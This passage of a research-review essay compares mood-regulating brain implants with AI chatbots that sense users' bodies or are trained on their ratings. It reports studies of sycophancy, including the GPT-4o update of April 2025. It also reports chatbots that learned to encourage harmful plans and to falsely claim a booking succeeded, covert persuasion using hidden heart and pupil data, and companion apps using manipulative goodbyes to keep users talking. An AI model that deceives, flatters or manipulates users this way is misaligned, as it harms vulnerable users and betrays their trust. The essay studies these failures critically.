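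Much of the interview evidence comes from people imagining closed-loop stimulation. The 15 people whom Klein and colleagues interviewed in 2016 had fixed stimulation, so their reluctance to control the settings was partly a prediction about a device they had never used. In the study by Merner and colleagues, some participants had received adaptive stimulation and others had not yet. When asked about automatic changes, 17 of the 21 had no concerns. Two wanted to keep an on/off control in case of sudden side effects, and two thought their reactions to changes in stimulation made them poor candidates. None mentioned feeling like a robot, a common fear in the ethics literature.

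The best evidence from actual users concerns epilepsy. *Closed-Loop Neuromodulation and Self-Perception in Clinical Treatment of Refractory Epilepsy* followed 12 patients with an implant that detects abnormal activity and responds with stimulation. Patients and their caregivers generally did not attribute any change in personality or self-perception to the device. This is reassuring about brain implants that act on their own, but future psychiatric devices might change personality and behaviour on purpose, as Medical Xpress' *Epilepsy brain implant does not transform patients' sense of self* (2021) notes. Preventing seizures also does not raise the problem that regulating grief does, because grief can be an appropriate response to a loss and a seizure never is.

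Showing users what the device detects can help them feel in control, but it can also distress them. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six people with an implant that warned of likely seizures but did not stimulate. Four felt more confident or more in control, and one of them said of the device that "it became me". A fifth ignored the warnings. The sixth had never thought of herself as epileptic, and the constant beeping and red lights made her feel that she had "no control". She became very depressed. *Narrative Devices* argues that the original analysis took too narrow a view of how such information affects identity. In the epilepsy clinic, by contrast, stored recordings gave patients and clinicians a shared way to talk about the illness. A mood log could help some users in the same way, but others might start to see ordinary sadness as a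 symptom.

No published interview study appears to cover people living with a closed-loop implant for depression. The closest example is a participant with essential tremor in Merner and colleagues' study, who found that just thinking about their hands triggered the stimulation. The participant could report this, and the trial team was working on a solution. Someone whose sad thoughts triggered bursts too weak to feel would not know there was anything to report.

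## How AI systems read and steer a user's state

Users of a mood-sensing chatbot can read every reply it sends but may not know which signal prompted it. The chatbot has no electrode in the brain, so it relies on data from a watch, camera, microphone or keyboard. Bodily signals from these devices mostly reflect arousal, which rises with fear but also with excitement, exercise and coffee.

### What the signals reveal in daily life

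*Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses* describes how Garmin watches score their wearers' stress. An optical sensor on the wrist records the pulse, and every three minutes an algorithm computes a score from 0 to 100 based on heart rate variability, the small differences in the time between beats. The algorithm gives no score during exercise, so that physical effort isn't counted as mental stress.

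In *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues compared this score with how stressed students said they felt. For three months, the students wore the watch and answered four short surveys a day, rating the statement "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7. Among the 730 students with enough data, the standardized association between the two measures was 0.026, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

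When a student went from the lowest stress rating to the highest, the watch's score rose by about 3 points on average. A typical student's score had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so a 3-point rise would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The relationship also differed between students. If those differences follow a bell curve, as the statistical model assumes, about a third of students had scores that tended to fall when they felt more stressed.

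The study excluded people with moderate or severe depression, and the average stress rating was only 2.4, so the link may be stronger in people under more strain. The watch also did better on sleep, where the duration it recorded agreed reasonably well with how well students said they had slept.

A smaller study, *Are you stressed or just excited?*, suggests that the stress score may reflect positive emotions instead. It followed 95 students for 28 days and found that the score rose with moderate and strong positive emotions, but not with negative ones, and fell when students felt calm or relaxed. A system that tried to lower this score would sometimes calm people who were enjoying themselves, which is the mistake the imagined implant made with the wedding guest.

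A watch's stress readings can correlate weakly with self-reports even when its sensor works properly. *Measuring Perceived Stress in Healthy Adults in Daily Life* explains that bodily and felt stress are distinct processes on different timescales, and often correlate only modestly. A person's body can be under strain without the person noticing, and a doctor might want to know about it. But a chatbot that tells users they seem upset is making a claim about their feelings, and the watch's readings are poor evidence for that claim.

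Laboratory results look far better. *Fusing Wearable Biosensors with Artificial Intelligence for Mental Health Monitoring* lists a study in which 32 people wore smartwatches or wristbands during a lecture, an exam and a recovery period, and rated their stress once for each. Classifiers reached 94 percent accuracy using heart signals and 100 percent using skin conductance, which rises as people sweat. But each person had only one session of each type, so a classifier could do well without detecting stress if it picked up some other difference between the exam and the other sessions, such as posture.

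Many of these studies also test the same few people. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools* (Sathyanarayana, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of stress detection in students. Half of them (67) relied on a single dataset of 15 people. Skin conductance was the most common signal.

Even in the laboratory, mental stress is harder to detect than physical stress. In *Differentiating Physical and Psychological Stress Using Wearable Physiological Signals and Salivary Cortisol* (2026), a classifier using only wearable signals detected 83 percent of episodes of physical stress from cycling, but only 50 percent of episodes of psychological stress from a standard social stress test. It misclassified the other half of the psychological stress episodes as rest. Adding the stress hormone cortisol raised overall accuracy from 78 to 94 percent, but the researchers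 measured cortisol in saliva, which a watch cannot do.

Other signals are ambiguous too. Pupils widen with arousal and mental effort, but also when the light dims. A smile may just be polite, and someone may raise their voice because the room is noisy. *AnnoSense* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) draws on psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory that the brain constructs emotions from bodily sensations, past experience and the situation. If this is right, no sensor can reliably identify an emotion without information about the person's situation.

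Text can supply some of that context. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of emotional understanding in which GPT-4 outscored 89 percent of human participants, but also a study in which language models understood the finer points of users' experiences much less well than people did. A written test has to describe the situation, whereas a user who types "I'm fine" may leave out all the relevant details.

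More data may help, but emotion-labelled data is scarce. In *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue for training large general models on sensor data, as developers train language models on text. Three of the emotion-labelled datasets they list cover 44, 49 and 77 people, whereas one collection of heart recordings with disease labels covers about 45,000.

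### How a reading becomes a reply

Most systems turn a signal into text before the language model receives it. Liu and colleagues reviewed 45 tools that use language models to help people track or manage their emotions, and 27 of them took in only text. Six worked with speech but transcribed it first, so the model received the words without the tone of voice. Two used a camera and passed on a label for the user's facial expression. Of the three that used bodily signals, two sent the model an emotion label and one sent heart rate figures with some context.

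Liu and colleagues warn that this conversion loses information and passes errors along. For example, if a user has just run upstairs, a classifier may label their racing pulse "stressed". A language model that receives only the label cannot tell that it is wrong, and may ask a cheerful user what is the matter.

An implant's target is a range for a brain rhythm, but an AI system's target is often an instruction in ordinary language, which the developer writes into the model's prompt. Three systems show how much this instruction can vary. *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave a stress-support chatbot access to data from a smart ring. *Affective Agent* (Mun, Wan and Janapa Reddi, 2026) describes a system designed to adjust a room in response to its occupant's body. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gave heart and pupil data to a chatbot that was trying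 to change people's minds.

| | MEM-STRESS | Affective Agent | *Sensed but Not Told* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | Changes in sleep, heart rate and activity, in sentences | Summaries of bodily signals every five minutes, with classifier results | Variation in heart rate and pupil size during each turn |
| Target | Help with everyday stress | Less strain and more comfort | Agreement with the chatbot's opinion |
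| What the system can do | Talk and suggest exercises | Change light, temperature or sound | Choose the next argument and its tone |
| Tested on | 60 adults over four weeks | Simulated users | 24 adults in one session |

The first system could have used the same sensors as the third. Whether such a system serves the user or manipulates them depends on the instruction it is given, which the user normally never sees.

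### Products and prototypes

None of those three systems is a product. According to Singh and colleagues, the products on sale mainly track stress. The Oura Ring classifies the wearer's state as stressed, engaged, relaxed or restored, and devices from Apple, Samsung, Fitbit and Garmin also track stress or well-being. Several devices now let wearers keep a diary of their emotions alongside the readings. Showing a stress score is only the measuring half of a loop, because the wearer decides what to do about it.

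Garmin publishes a guide to its stress score, in which 0 to 25 means rest and 76 to 100 means high stress. But Siepe and colleagues note that the company behind the algorithm has not described it in enough detail for anyone to reproduce it.

The other half of the loop is now fairly easy to add. Shimgekar and colleagues fetched the ring's data through the manufacturer's interface for outside software and passed them to a general-purpose language model. A small developer could do the same without making any hardware.

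Dongre, Neupane and colleagues (2026) built a phone app along these lines, called EmBot, and describe it in *Exploring Expert Perspectives on Wearable-Triggered LLM Conversational Support for Daily Stress Management*. When a wearable device detects stress, the app sends a notification. The chatbot starts a conversation only after the user confirms, rejects or explains the detection. The researchers showed the app to 15 mental health experts using simulated stress events, so whether it helps is still unknown. Some experts wanted the chatbot to explain what had triggered it, such as a rise in heart rate. They also suggested limiting the number of alerts, much as the San Francisco team limited its patient's daily bursts.

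Shimgekar and colleagues cite a four-week workplace study that compared stress prompts triggered by a sensor with prompts sent on a schedule. People completed more exercises with the sensor-triggered prompts, but their stress did not fall significantly more. Good timing may therefore get people to use a tool more without making the tool more effective.

### MEM-STRESS: a chatbot that remembers the body

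Shimgekar and colleagues recruited 60 adults from a university community who had everyday stress and reported no clinical mental health diagnosis. Half used the chatbot with the ring, and half used a version whose memory held only past conversations. Each person had up to 13 sessions over four weeks, one every two days.

The ring supplied about 160 measurements a day. Before each session, a simple program compared the previous day's measurements with the user's averages so far and wrote a sentence about each one, calling any change of less than 5 percent stable. The language model GPT-4.1-mini then wrote a cautious interpretation of these sentences. The chatbot, which ran on the same model, received all this along with hints, such as to offer a calming exercise if the heart data suggested activation. It chose from 48 exercises from dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches skills for coping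 with strong emotions.

The ring data changed the conversations. With it, the chatbot mentioned physical activity in 72 percent of sessions and sleep in 68 percent. It recommended one set of body-calming techniques, including paced breathing and cold water, in 14.5 percent of sessions, compared with 5.7 percent for the version without the ring. In the final questionnaire, 44 percent of the ring group praised how personal the replies were, compared with 14 percent of the other group, but the two groups rated the recommendations about equally.

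The effect on stress is uncertain. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 40, average stress fell from 23.9 to 20.5 in the ring group and from 22.4 to 21.6 in the other group. The ring group improved by an estimated 2.3 points more over 12 sessions, but the difference was not statistically significant (the confidence interval ran from 4.8 points in the ring group's favour to 0.1 against it). The study was too small to reliably detect anything but a fairly large effect.

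Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret, because the researchers did not assign people to groups at random. The two groups answered different flyers, one of which advertised the ring. The ring group also started out more stressed, so part of its improvement may be a return towards the average. Only that group wore rings, so the novelty of the device could have helped regardless of how the chatbot used the data. Mood improved during sessions by similar amounts in both groups.

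The chatbot sometimes drew wrong conclusions from the readings. In the ring group, 48 percent of participants reported sensor or tracking problems, such as runs logged as swimming. One participant slept well and received a high sleep score, but the chatbot called the sleep bad. Another felt guilty about a few unproductive days, and the chatbot explained that their body was showing signs of stress and poor recovery. The participant replied that they had been travelling with their partner.

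The developers had expected such disagreements and told the chatbot to give priority to the user's account. They now recommend also presenting a reading as a question. I think this is the study's most useful lesson, because a user who hears "you seem strained" may simply believe it. Participants in the ring group also wrote less about their stress than the others. Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that the data may have replaced some of the participants' own reflection.

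MEM-STRESS is only partly a closed loop. New ring data reach the chatbot before each session, but the system does not link an exercise to the readings that followed it, so it cannot learn from those readings which exercises work.

### Affective Agent: adjusting the room

Every five minutes, the system designed by Mun and colleagues summarises signals such as pulse and skin conductance, and three classifiers estimate the wearer's stress, mental workload and thermal comfort. A language model small enough to run on the device then decides whether to intervene, wait or do nothing. An intervention might be slightly warmer lighting. The model processes the evidence twice, first to propose an action and then to check it against the wearer's schedule, preferences and history.

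The device stores its last five interventions and how the wearer's body responded to each. It treats a preference as established only after at least 20 pieces of feedback and five days of activity. Separate software enforces safety limits on what the model may change. None of the data leave the device, which helps protect the wearer's privacy.

Mun and colleagues tested the design on 1,600 decisions in simulated scenarios. Two versions chose correctly 78 and 81 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for a controller with fixed rules. Memory mattered most for choosing what to adjust. Without it, one version's accuracy on that choice fell from 86 to 61 percent.

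These figures measure agreement with the simulator, which defined the right choice in each case. They cannot show that anyone would feel better, and the simulated users never rejected a change because they were in a bad mood. The models' stated confidence also differed from their actual accuracy by about 25 to 30 percentage points on average. The safety software makes the system do nothing when confidence is low, but this protects the wearer only if stated confidence tracks accuracy.

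Real rooms would also make it harder to tell what caused a change in the user's state. If the lights dim just as a programmer fixes a difficult bug and their pulse falls, the system may wrongly attribute the drop to the lights. Skipping some changes at random would help expose the error, as it would with an implant. The wearer may be unable to correct it, because a gradual change in lighting, like the San Francisco patient's bursts, can be too slight to notice.

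### *Sensed but Not Told*: hidden signals in an argument

In Wei and colleagues' persuasion experiment, 24 people aged 18 to 40 wore virtual reality headsets with a built-in heart rate sensor and cameras that measured their pupils. Each had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-4 Turbo. Participants chose topics they had clear opinions on from a list that included education and the cost of living, and the chatbot argued the opposite side.

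In two of the conversations, the model received figures for how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during the latest turn, along with their resting averages. Its prompt included instructions to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt its argument without mentioning the signals. In the other two, it received neither the data nor these instructions. Participants learned about the sensing only after one conversation of each kind.

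While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the signals and 2.33 without them. Across both halves of the experiment, participants also shifted towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53 percent) and 12 of 46 without it (26 percent). The average extra shift was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, though the confidence interval ran from 0.06 to 1.07, so the true effect could be very small. Participants gave these ratings straight after each conversation, so it is unclear whether the changes lasted.

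The experiment did not test whether the chatbot read people's emotions correctly, so it cannot confirm the obvious explanation that the chatbot read those emotions and exploited them. In a preliminary study, four judges compared replies written with and without the signals. They saw evidence of adaptation to emotion in 99.6 percent of judgements when the model had both the signals and an instruction to use them, 15 percent with the instruction alone and 3 percent with the signals alone. The combination visibly changed the replies, but the model could have produced the same effect while guessing the emotion wrongly.

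The main experiment always switched the body data and the instructions on or off together, so it can't separate their effects. The instruction to choose a tone may have made the chatbot more assertive regardless of the person's heart readings. The transcripts fit this explanation, since 68 percent of its replies contained a question mark with sensing on, compared with 92 percent with sensing off. A better control would give the model the same instructions with another person's readings, much as PReSiDio uses a sham marker to trigger stimulation. If the chatbot were just as persuasive with those readings, the person's own data would have made no difference.

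The sample was also small, and GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023. Newer models might use the signals better, or might argue so well without them that the signals add little. Wei and colleagues are therefore right to present the result as a demonstration that hidden sensing can change an argument's effect, not as an estimate of how much.

The second half of the experiment suggests that knowing about the sensing may not protect users. Once participants knew, they rated the chatbot as less persuasive overall, and the advantage of sensing shrank from 1.42 points to a statistically insignificant 0.33. But there was no clear evidence that their opinions moved any less. The disclosure always came at the midpoint, so tiredness or familiarity could also explain the lower ratings. One participant knew that the chatbot was using their body's signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing" with them.

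## What happens when conversational AI is tuned to users' reactions

A chatbot can adapt to people's feelings without any sensor, because its developer can record how they react to it. These reactions include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, how long users stay, and whether they come back the next day. A developer who uses them to change the model creates a second feedback loop, much slower than the one inside a conversation. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released five major updates to its GPT-4o model in the year after its launch in May 2024, or about one every ten weeks. Each update changed the replies for everyone who used the model, whereas a clinician who adjusts an implant changes one patient's treatment.

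### From a reaction to a changed model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company turns a general language model into a chatbot. Developers first train the model on examples of ideal replies, which people or other models have written. Reinforcement learning then repeats a cycle:

1. The model writes replies to a prompt.
2. Several reward signals score each reply, for example on whether it is correct, helpful, safe and likely to please users.
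3. The training software combines the scores, using weights that the developers have chosen.
4. It adjusts the model so that replies with high scores become more likely and replies with low scores less likely.

No user has seen these new replies, so the score for pleasing users usually comes from a proxy model trained on past ratings.

Reactions also matter after training. OpenAI runs A/B tests, in which it gives a promising new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings and usage with those of other users. A developer that repeatedly kept the version with more return visits would select for whatever brings people back, even if it never trained on reactions.

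| What the developer records | What it can strengthen besides usefulness |
|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Agreement and flattery |
| Length of a session | Replies that make it awkward to leave |
| Return visits | Attachment and reliance |

The weights in step 3 can matter as much as the signals. Suppose a user wants to quit a job tomorrow with no savings. A cautious reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for predicted approval, while an enthusiastic one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and quality has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

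- cautious reply: 0.8 − 0.3w
- enthusiastic reply: 0.6 + 0.3w

The two are equal when w is one-third. If the developers raise w from 0.30 to 0.35, training switches from favouring the cautious reply to favouring the enthusiastic one, although neither reply has become better or worse.

Training on users' ratings optimizes how users feel only to the extent that the ratings reflect their feelings. A programmer may press thumbs-up because the code works, and any pleasure is a by-product, but someone who has just described a break-up is probably rating how the reply made them feel.

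### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The updated model also encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

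The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with changes involving memory and newer data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each of those other changes had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a test that removed one change at a time, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

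OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users reacted well. An A/B test that counts thumbs-up ratings is unlikely to catch a fault caused by training on thumbs-up ratings, just as an implant cannot detect an error in its own marker.

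Users approved of behaviour that OpenAI itself did not consider good. OpenAI published no measurements of users' moods or of how their lives went, so the episode doesn't show that mood and welfare diverged. The company said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight and would let testers' doubts block a release even when the numbers looked good. The second change is probably more useful, because satisfied users may not know what they would have learned from a more candid reply.

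### Models that learn whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on feedback from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and used other language models to simulate the users and rate the conversations. They then trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations, generated new ones with the updated model, and repeated the process.

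In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, and gave better ratings if it supported them. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging them. In another setting, a chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. The chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through.

Few real users would reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so the researchers also tried a population in which only 2 percent of users did. Those users' descriptions suggested they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged their harmful plans but gave the other 98 percent appropriate advice.

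Such behaviour would barely show in overall ratings. Suppose 70 percent of users give a thumbs-up to good advice, and harmful encouragement raises this to 90 percent among the 2 percent who are vulnerable. The overall rate then rises from 70 to 70.4 percent, which a product team might miss or see as a tiny improvement.

The usual remedies worked only partly. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to filter out bad conversations often helped, but in the booking task it replaced lies about the booking with another form of deception, in which the chatbot tried to talk users out of the trip. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in the harmful models. Similar problems appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

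The users in these experiments were simulated, so nobody's mood or welfare changed. Williams and colleagues built the gap between approval and good advice into the simulation, and showed that training will exploit such a gap where one exists. They argue that the result matters even if only a small minority of real people rate bad advice highly. That is plausible, but the experiments can't show how large that minority is, or whether a company's other reward signals would outweigh its ratings.

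*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or lead to actions at odds with the user's values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

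The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received thumbs-up ratings more often than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. But ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and one commented "it wasn't me", much like the OCD patient whose sex drive had changed under stimulation.

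Ratings can therefore correct mistakes that users notice before the conversation ends, but can also reward some that they don't. This is the most relevant evidence from everyday use, but it concerns approval and signs of risk rather than mood and welfare. Users also rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, the kind developers use in training to predict which replies people will prefer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference. Choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest did not make such deference much more common, so the model, which developers had trained to value honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, was a safer guide than raw ratings. But choosing replies this way did not make harmful deference much rarer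 either.

### Companions that delay a goodbye

Companion apps often earn money from advertising, subscriptions or extra purchases, so their makers have a reason to keep users talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six popular apps responded when a user said goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, they had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the companion and then say it was leaving. They judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative.

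The share of manipulative replies was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 percent for Talkie, 31 percent for Replika, 26.5 percent for Character.ai and 13.5 percent for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none. The paper's headline figure of 37 percent is the average of the other five apps, and including Flourish lowers it to 31 percent.

The researchers then tested such replies on people. In one experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion answered with either an ordinary goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could leave or keep chatting.

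| The companion's reply | Average time before leaving | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| A complaint that the user has not answered | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
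| A plea that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained many of the extra messages. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed, and the plea designed to provoke guilt was the least effective of the five. In about three-quarters of 250 conversations where people kept writing after a manipulative reply, the person said again that they wanted to leave.

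A developer who rewarded longer sessions would count an angry "You can't stop me" as a success. Return visits might be a better signal, because in a later experiment the tactics made people more likely to say they would abandon the app. But people may not do what they say they will, especially if they are already attached to a companion.

In the experiment, engagement diverged from enjoyment for a minute or so, in people who had used the companion for 15 minutes. The experiment did not measure welfare. The audit also can't show why the apps behave as they do. Their makers may have trained them on session length or instructed the characters to be clingy, or the underlying models may have learned this behavior from romantic fiction, in which case no one would have optimized users' feelings.

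### Loneliness and dependence among ChatGPT users

Effects on welfare take longer to appear. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab looked for them over four weeks, asking people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the study.

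On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less with other people. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the season or something else could have caused either change. People who used it for longer each day were lonelier at the end, socialized less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so those having a bad month might have turned to the chatbot more.

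The comparison between voice and text is stronger because the researchers assigned people to each at random. For a given amount of use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people with text. But people with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. If longer use does harm, comparing people at equal usage leaves out the harm that the engaging voice causes by getting them to talk longer.

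The main results concern loneliness, social contact and dependence. They do not establish whether heavy users felt better during their conversations, so they don't show that affect and welfare diverged. GPT-4o did not adapt to participants' scores during the trial, so any effect on loneliness was a by-product.

Averages may also hide what happens to the few people who use a chatbot mainly for emotional support. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and looked closely at about 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode. Most signs of emotional involvement, such as seeking support or expressing affection, were rare or absent for most of these users, but for a small number they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

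*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again after about a year. Consistent with the trial's findings on heavy use, sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people had less contact with others. The result held among the 331 people who were still using chatbots. The study is a useful addition to the four-week trial because a year is long enough for habits to change. But almost two-thirds of the original group did not return, and the researchers' statistical correction for this relies on assumptions about the missing people. The study also did not assign companionship at random, so a worsening social life may have come first.

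### When warmth wears off

The clearest evidence that mood and welfare can diverge comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how strongly a chatbot based on Llama-3.1-70B tried to form a relationship with the user by finding a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to such behaviour, then adding or subtracting it in measured amounts. The warmest of the five versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant.

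The team randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. The differences are in points on scales of 0 to 100, except for emotional health.

| Measure | Average difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 points higher | Fell from 11 points to 4 |
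| Mood after a conversation | 2.5 points better | Shrank |
| Sadness when conversations end | 6.0 points higher | Grew |
| Interest in future AI companionship | 5.8 points higher | Measured only before and after |
| Emotional health at the end | No difference | Measured only before and after |

The emotional health measure combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general well-being. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better, so the trial was large enough to rule out all but a very small effect. The social health measure, which covered loneliness and social contact, did not differ significantly either.

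Users' moods improved slightly with the warmer chatbots while their welfare stayed the same, so affect and welfare diverged only in a limited sense. The trial did not find that the warmer chatbots made people's lives worse. A hedonist could even count the better moods as a small gain in themselves, unless the growing sadness at parting cancelled it out.

Attachment is the more worrying result. Kirk and colleagues classified 23 percent of participants as wanting the chatbot more over the month while liking it less, a combination that also occurs in addiction. Relationship-seeking versions produced about one extra case for every 23 people, and about one for every 11 among people who also discussed personal matters instead of politics. However, the classification depends on trends in a few weekly ratings, and much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to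 lose access. Some sadness at the end of a month of daily conversations is normal and need not indicate dependence.

Engagement and attachment were highest with the moderately relationship-seeking version, set at 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, and lower with the warmest version. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale, and estimated that the median 2025 model was at about 0.28. Making such a model somewhat warmer would probably increase users' attachment.

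The trial also shows why the timing of feedback matters. A developer who collected ratings after the first conversation would find an 11-point advantage for warmth, almost three times the advantage a month later. Over that month, participants came to like the colder versions more. Training on first impressions would therefore favour warmth more than users' later opinions justify, even leaving their welfare aside.

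But Kirk and colleagues set the chatbot's warmth themselves, and it never learned from participants' ratings. Their trial tests how a warmer chatbot affects its users, whereas Williams and colleagues tested what a chatbot learns from ratings. OpenAI's update gave real users a chatbot trained on user feedback, but no measurements of their welfare have been published. A direct test would train one chatbot on users' immediate reactions and another without them, randomly assign people to one of the two, and follow their moods and lives for several months.

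### Trials with benefits or little effect

Some chatbots have helped people. In 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, in 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, depressive symptoms had fallen more in people who used the chatbot than in people on a waiting list. Those on the waiting list knew they were not being treated, so expectation may explain part of the difference. Still, the improvement was in depressive symptoms, which are a better indicator of welfare than a momentary mood rating.

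Therabot's developers trained it on therapeutic conversations written for that training. They built it to improve how people feel, but it did not learn from whether users enjoyed each reply. Its success is therefore good evidence that a chatbot can relieve symptoms, but weak evidence about chatbots tuned to users' reactions.

Companions can also reduce loneliness, at least for a while. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research, in which people talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. This eased their loneliness, largely because they felt heard. In this case people both felt better and were less lonely, but a week is too short to show whether the companion displaced other relationships.

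*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a longer trial, which assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming, which counts against the idea that companions are unusually addictive. But the trial was too small to detect a serious problem that affects one user in fifty, because only about two of the roughly 90 companion users would have it.

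Long exposure to a chatbot with a hidden aim can also have little effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (1 percentage point), compared with 0.36 standard deviations (21 points) for the single open conversation.

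The large effect of open persuasion fits other results. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much in donations as professional canvassers. The advantage seemed to come from how much information the systems could supply quickly, which is hard to do covertly.

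The covert experiment measured neither mood nor welfare, so it can't show whether the two diverge. It is evidence against the assumption that any hidden influence must build up to a large effect over many weeks. It is less reassuring about mood, because an economic policy comes up in only some conversations, whereas a chatbot can affect a user's mood in all of them. The covert chatbot also promoted a fixed opinion, while a model trained on users' reactions can keep whatever works and drop the rest.

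## Where the comparison between implants and AI companions holds and where it fails

Steinert and Friedrich (2019), in *Wired Emotions*, offer two rough tests for judging brain–computer interfaces that detect or alter emotions. They find direct stimulation more troubling than indirect influence, such as music that a computer picks to suit a listener's brain readings, because stimulation intervenes more deeply and may cause irreversible changes. They also find consumer products more troubling than clinical ones, because clinics have strict procedures for limiting harm and informing patients. An implant for depression acts directly on the brain but under clinical care, while an AI companion influences mood indirectly but is a consumer product, so each lesson from implants has to be checked separately before it is applied to companions.

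### Diagnosis and consent

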